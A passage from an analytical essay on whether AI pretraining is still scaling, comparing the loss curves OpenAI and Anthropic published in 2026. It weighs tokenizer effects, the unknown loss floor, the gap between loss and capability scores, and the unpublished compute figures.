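The left side, −ln Q, is 0 when every answer is right and grows as accuracy falls. It shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. If it shrank by 30% each time, accuracy would rise from 50% to 62%, then 71%, then 79%. When accuracy is close to 100%, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, so the formula becomes the power law that Thompson and colleagues fitted to ImageNet.

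Krajewski and colleagues report that predicting scores directly from compute worked better for larger models than the usual two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Errors in the two steps compound. If a test score changes by 3 points for every 0.01 of loss, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 puts the score off by 6 points, before counting any error in the second fit.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues show that loss is often a poor guide to task scores, and Krajewski and colleagues agree that predicting scores through loss is unreliable. The smooth curves in Krajewski and colleagues' paper come from one team's training recipe, at a fixed ratio of data to model size, on well-known benchmarks that models of this size can do. Lourie and colleagues included tasks without that advantage and compared models trained on different text.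 A pooled regression is more like Lourie and colleagues' comparison, because developers change their training text and recipes with every release.

The direct formula also doesn't help find a plateau, because its predicted accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. A lower ceiling could only show up as a poor fit. Even a run at both of the paper's maximum values would use about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

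### What OpenAI published

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that charts the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. The losses are log-perplexities on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase, measured before reinforcement learning. The post reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

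Expressed as probabilities, these numbers are 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the 0.76 model. Each is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

Most of the fall in loss came in 2026. GPT-5.2's base model had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later. 机器之心 reads GPT-4o and o1 off the chart at 0.904, o3 at 0.902 and GPT-4.5, the only model before 2026 with a clearly lower loss, at 0.876. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November is at 0.732.

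METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the change of pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

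Loss fell little for most of the early period, which the single slope doesn't show. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, but o3's, two years later, was less than 0.01 below GPT-4's. Someone looking only at the losses up to o3, excluding GPT-4.5's, could have made a good case that pretraining had stalled.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, collected press reports that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's next large model, known as Orion and later released as GPT-4.5, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The article also gave a rival explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected and that Anthropic had used it to improve a smaller model instead of selling it.

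Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, treats OpenAI's chart as conclusive evidence in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Through 2025 he had argued that pretraining was still improving but had become boring because reinforcement learning got the attention. He is right that loss has not stopped falling, but the chart is close to flat from 2023 to 2025, which is harder to reconcile with his title.

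### Why it was flat and then fell

OpenAI may not have been using much more compute during the flat stretch, so the stretch doesn't show that more compute had stopped lowering the loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum thread on LessWrong, proposes this as the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems, applied the accumulated research to a new model in about March 2026 and used its spare compute for a quick series of larger runs. The commenter points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that model as the product of two years of research, and that five or six months is long enough for another large run. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened.

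OpenAI's explanation is compatible with it. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems automating the work, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

If this is right, the flat years and the steep months are both poor evidence about returns to compute. A plot of loss against date is flat when a company keeps training models of the same size, no matter how much better a bigger model would have done, and steep when several years of postponed improvements arrive together. The steepness also depends on where the analyst places the break, as it does for Anthropic's capability scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the trend in those scores sped up 1.86-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold with a break at Opus 4.6, the next version.

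### The unknown floor

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. The size of each improvement depends heavily on that number. The next table uses three invented values for the irreducible loss and shows what share of the removable loss each step eliminates.

| Invented floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to a 2026 model (0.91 to 0.76) | To the unreleased model (0.76 to 0.73) |
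|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 48% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 28% | 71% | 50% |

The chart looks the same whatever the floor on the loss is. If the floor is 0, progress since GPT-4 has been modest and almost all of the loss remains. If it is 0.7, OpenAI has removed most of the loss above the floor that remained with GPT-4, and the last step of 0.03 halved the remainder.

How an observer should interpret a future slowdown also depends on the floor. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, but thinks that smaller drops in loss will then correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The flattening follows from the arithmetic, but the larger gains are a conjecture. Relying on it is risky because it would let someone call a flattening curve good news whatever the cause. He also expects new capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast assumes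 a floor below 0.68, since no model could reach that range if the floor were 0.7.

### Whether the measurement is sound

Toby Ord, the philosopher who had criticised the 2020 charts for their logarithmic axes, worries that the shape of the new curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out data set is small. But every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all. This makes the differences between the models' results more reliable than the results themselves.

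A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could do more damage. OpenAI's public models switched to a new one with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives each one more to predict. Take a model with a loss of 0.90 on tokens of four characters each. An equally good model whose tokens average 4.2 characters would have a loss of 0.945. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could conceal real progress. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text:

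bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

The choice of text could exaggerate the fall in 2026. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it gains nothing on other text. And if AI models wrote some of the held-out code, newer models trained on similar output might find it unusually easy to predict. Nothing public shows that this happened, but a loss measured only on one company's code can't rule it out. OpenAI's post notes that code would be a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

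Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So at least one other developer has reached a loss well below GPT-4's on the same text. Anthropic measured its models on different data, which provides a better check on the trend.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's Kaplan, lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, published the losses of his company's models in reply to Pachocki. They run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an unreleased model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan warns against comparing the curve's height with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable.

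Percentage changes avoid the problem of units but not that of the floor. The annual rates below are calculated from the losses and dates that 机器之心 gives.

| Period | Models | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 6% |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 9% |
| April to September 2026 | Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 | 0.250 to 0.243 | 7% |
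| August to November 2026 | Three unreleased models | 0.238 to 0.225 | 20% |

On the same measure, OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before the break and by 15 to 20% a year after it. Anthropic's loss never stalled for as long, and its decline did not suddenly accelerate in 2026 among the models the company announced. The decline in the last row is as steep as OpenAI's recent trend, but that row covers only three months.

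Plotting some models by release date and others by when they existed inside the company also makes the end of the curve look steeper. The unreleased model from August (0.238) already had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.237), which Anthropic released later. Together, the two disclosures are strong evidence that loss is still falling at both companies, on two different bodies of text, but much weaker evidence that the fall has sped up sevenfold in general.

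### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures here come from 机器之心, and IT之家 reports nearly the same ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's code) | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
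| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Scores rise 22 points from GPT-4o through o1 to o3, with almost no difference in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. More recently, the unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

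Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cautions against comparing it directly with the public index. The two indexes nevertheless agree well on the models that matter most here. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. The comparison between companies is less fair, because Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones.

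Pachocki would not dispute the table, since his post says that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do while leaving its perplexity unchanged. He thinks that pretraining creates new abilities and later training draws them out, and he credits GPT-4's loss with making productive step-by-step reasoning possible. Kaplan's figures are also consistent with this view, because o1's score could come from both a good base model and what OpenAI did with it.

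One pair of models in the table, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, supports Pachocki more directly. Neither had the reasoning training that distinguishes o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores a substantial 10 points higher, though the two may differ in other ways. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two scientists disagree mainly about policy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss limits that they won't cross until they can monitor models better, while Kaplan thinks loss alone is the wrong basis for such limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would help but prefer other measures.

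Over longer periods, changes in loss and ability correspond only loosely. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss barely changed while the public index rose by nearly 29 points. Then, as 机器之心 reports from METR's analysis, the decline in loss sped up by a factor of 4 to 10 in 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the index. The index's units are partly a matter of convention, which could explain part of this mismatch. But o3 outscores GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, which no choice of units can explain.

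A regression on pretraining compute therefore misses much of what separates recent models. If GPT-4o and o1 started from the same base model, as their equal losses suggest, the 6ND rule gives them the same compute. Yet their scores differ by 15 points, about a year's progress at the recent rate. A regression would attribute that difference to luck, the release date or the developer.

### No compute on the axis

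Neither company says how much compute each model used. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is too general to match to individual points on the curve. Raschka is confident that pretraining is still improving but would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, the curves show that loss continues to fall but not how much each tenfold increase in compute contributes.

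A rough calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code followed one of the two published laws. If the floor is 0, the exponent is 0.050, from the 2020 law. If there is a floor, the exponent is 0.15, from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. The observed losses then imply the following increases in effective compute since GPT-4, which include the benefit of better methods.

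| Invented floor | Exponent | Increase implied for GPT-4.5 (0.876) | Increase implied for the 2026 model (0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 2-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 2-fold | 80-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 3-fold | 4,000-fold |

The last column is useless for judging returns, since almost any history of spending and research at OpenAI would fit a range of 37 to 4,000. The GPT-4.5 column is more useful because it hardly depends on the floor. GPT-4.5's loss is what the laws predict for two to three times GPT-4's effective compute. If OpenAI used ten times as much as for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law, which is the kind of shortfall that Gwern Branwen said would count as real diminishing returns. Mertens and colleagues also found GPT-4.5 below their fitted line on MMLU-Pro.

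Both exponents come from experiments on other text, and the change of tokenizer could have raised GPT-4.5's loss by more than the whole difference between its loss and GPT-4's. GPT-4.5's training data may also have contained a smaller share of code than that of later models. OpenAI has not published the compute of either model or their losses in bits per byte. With those figures, an outsider could repeat the calculation properly in a few minutes.
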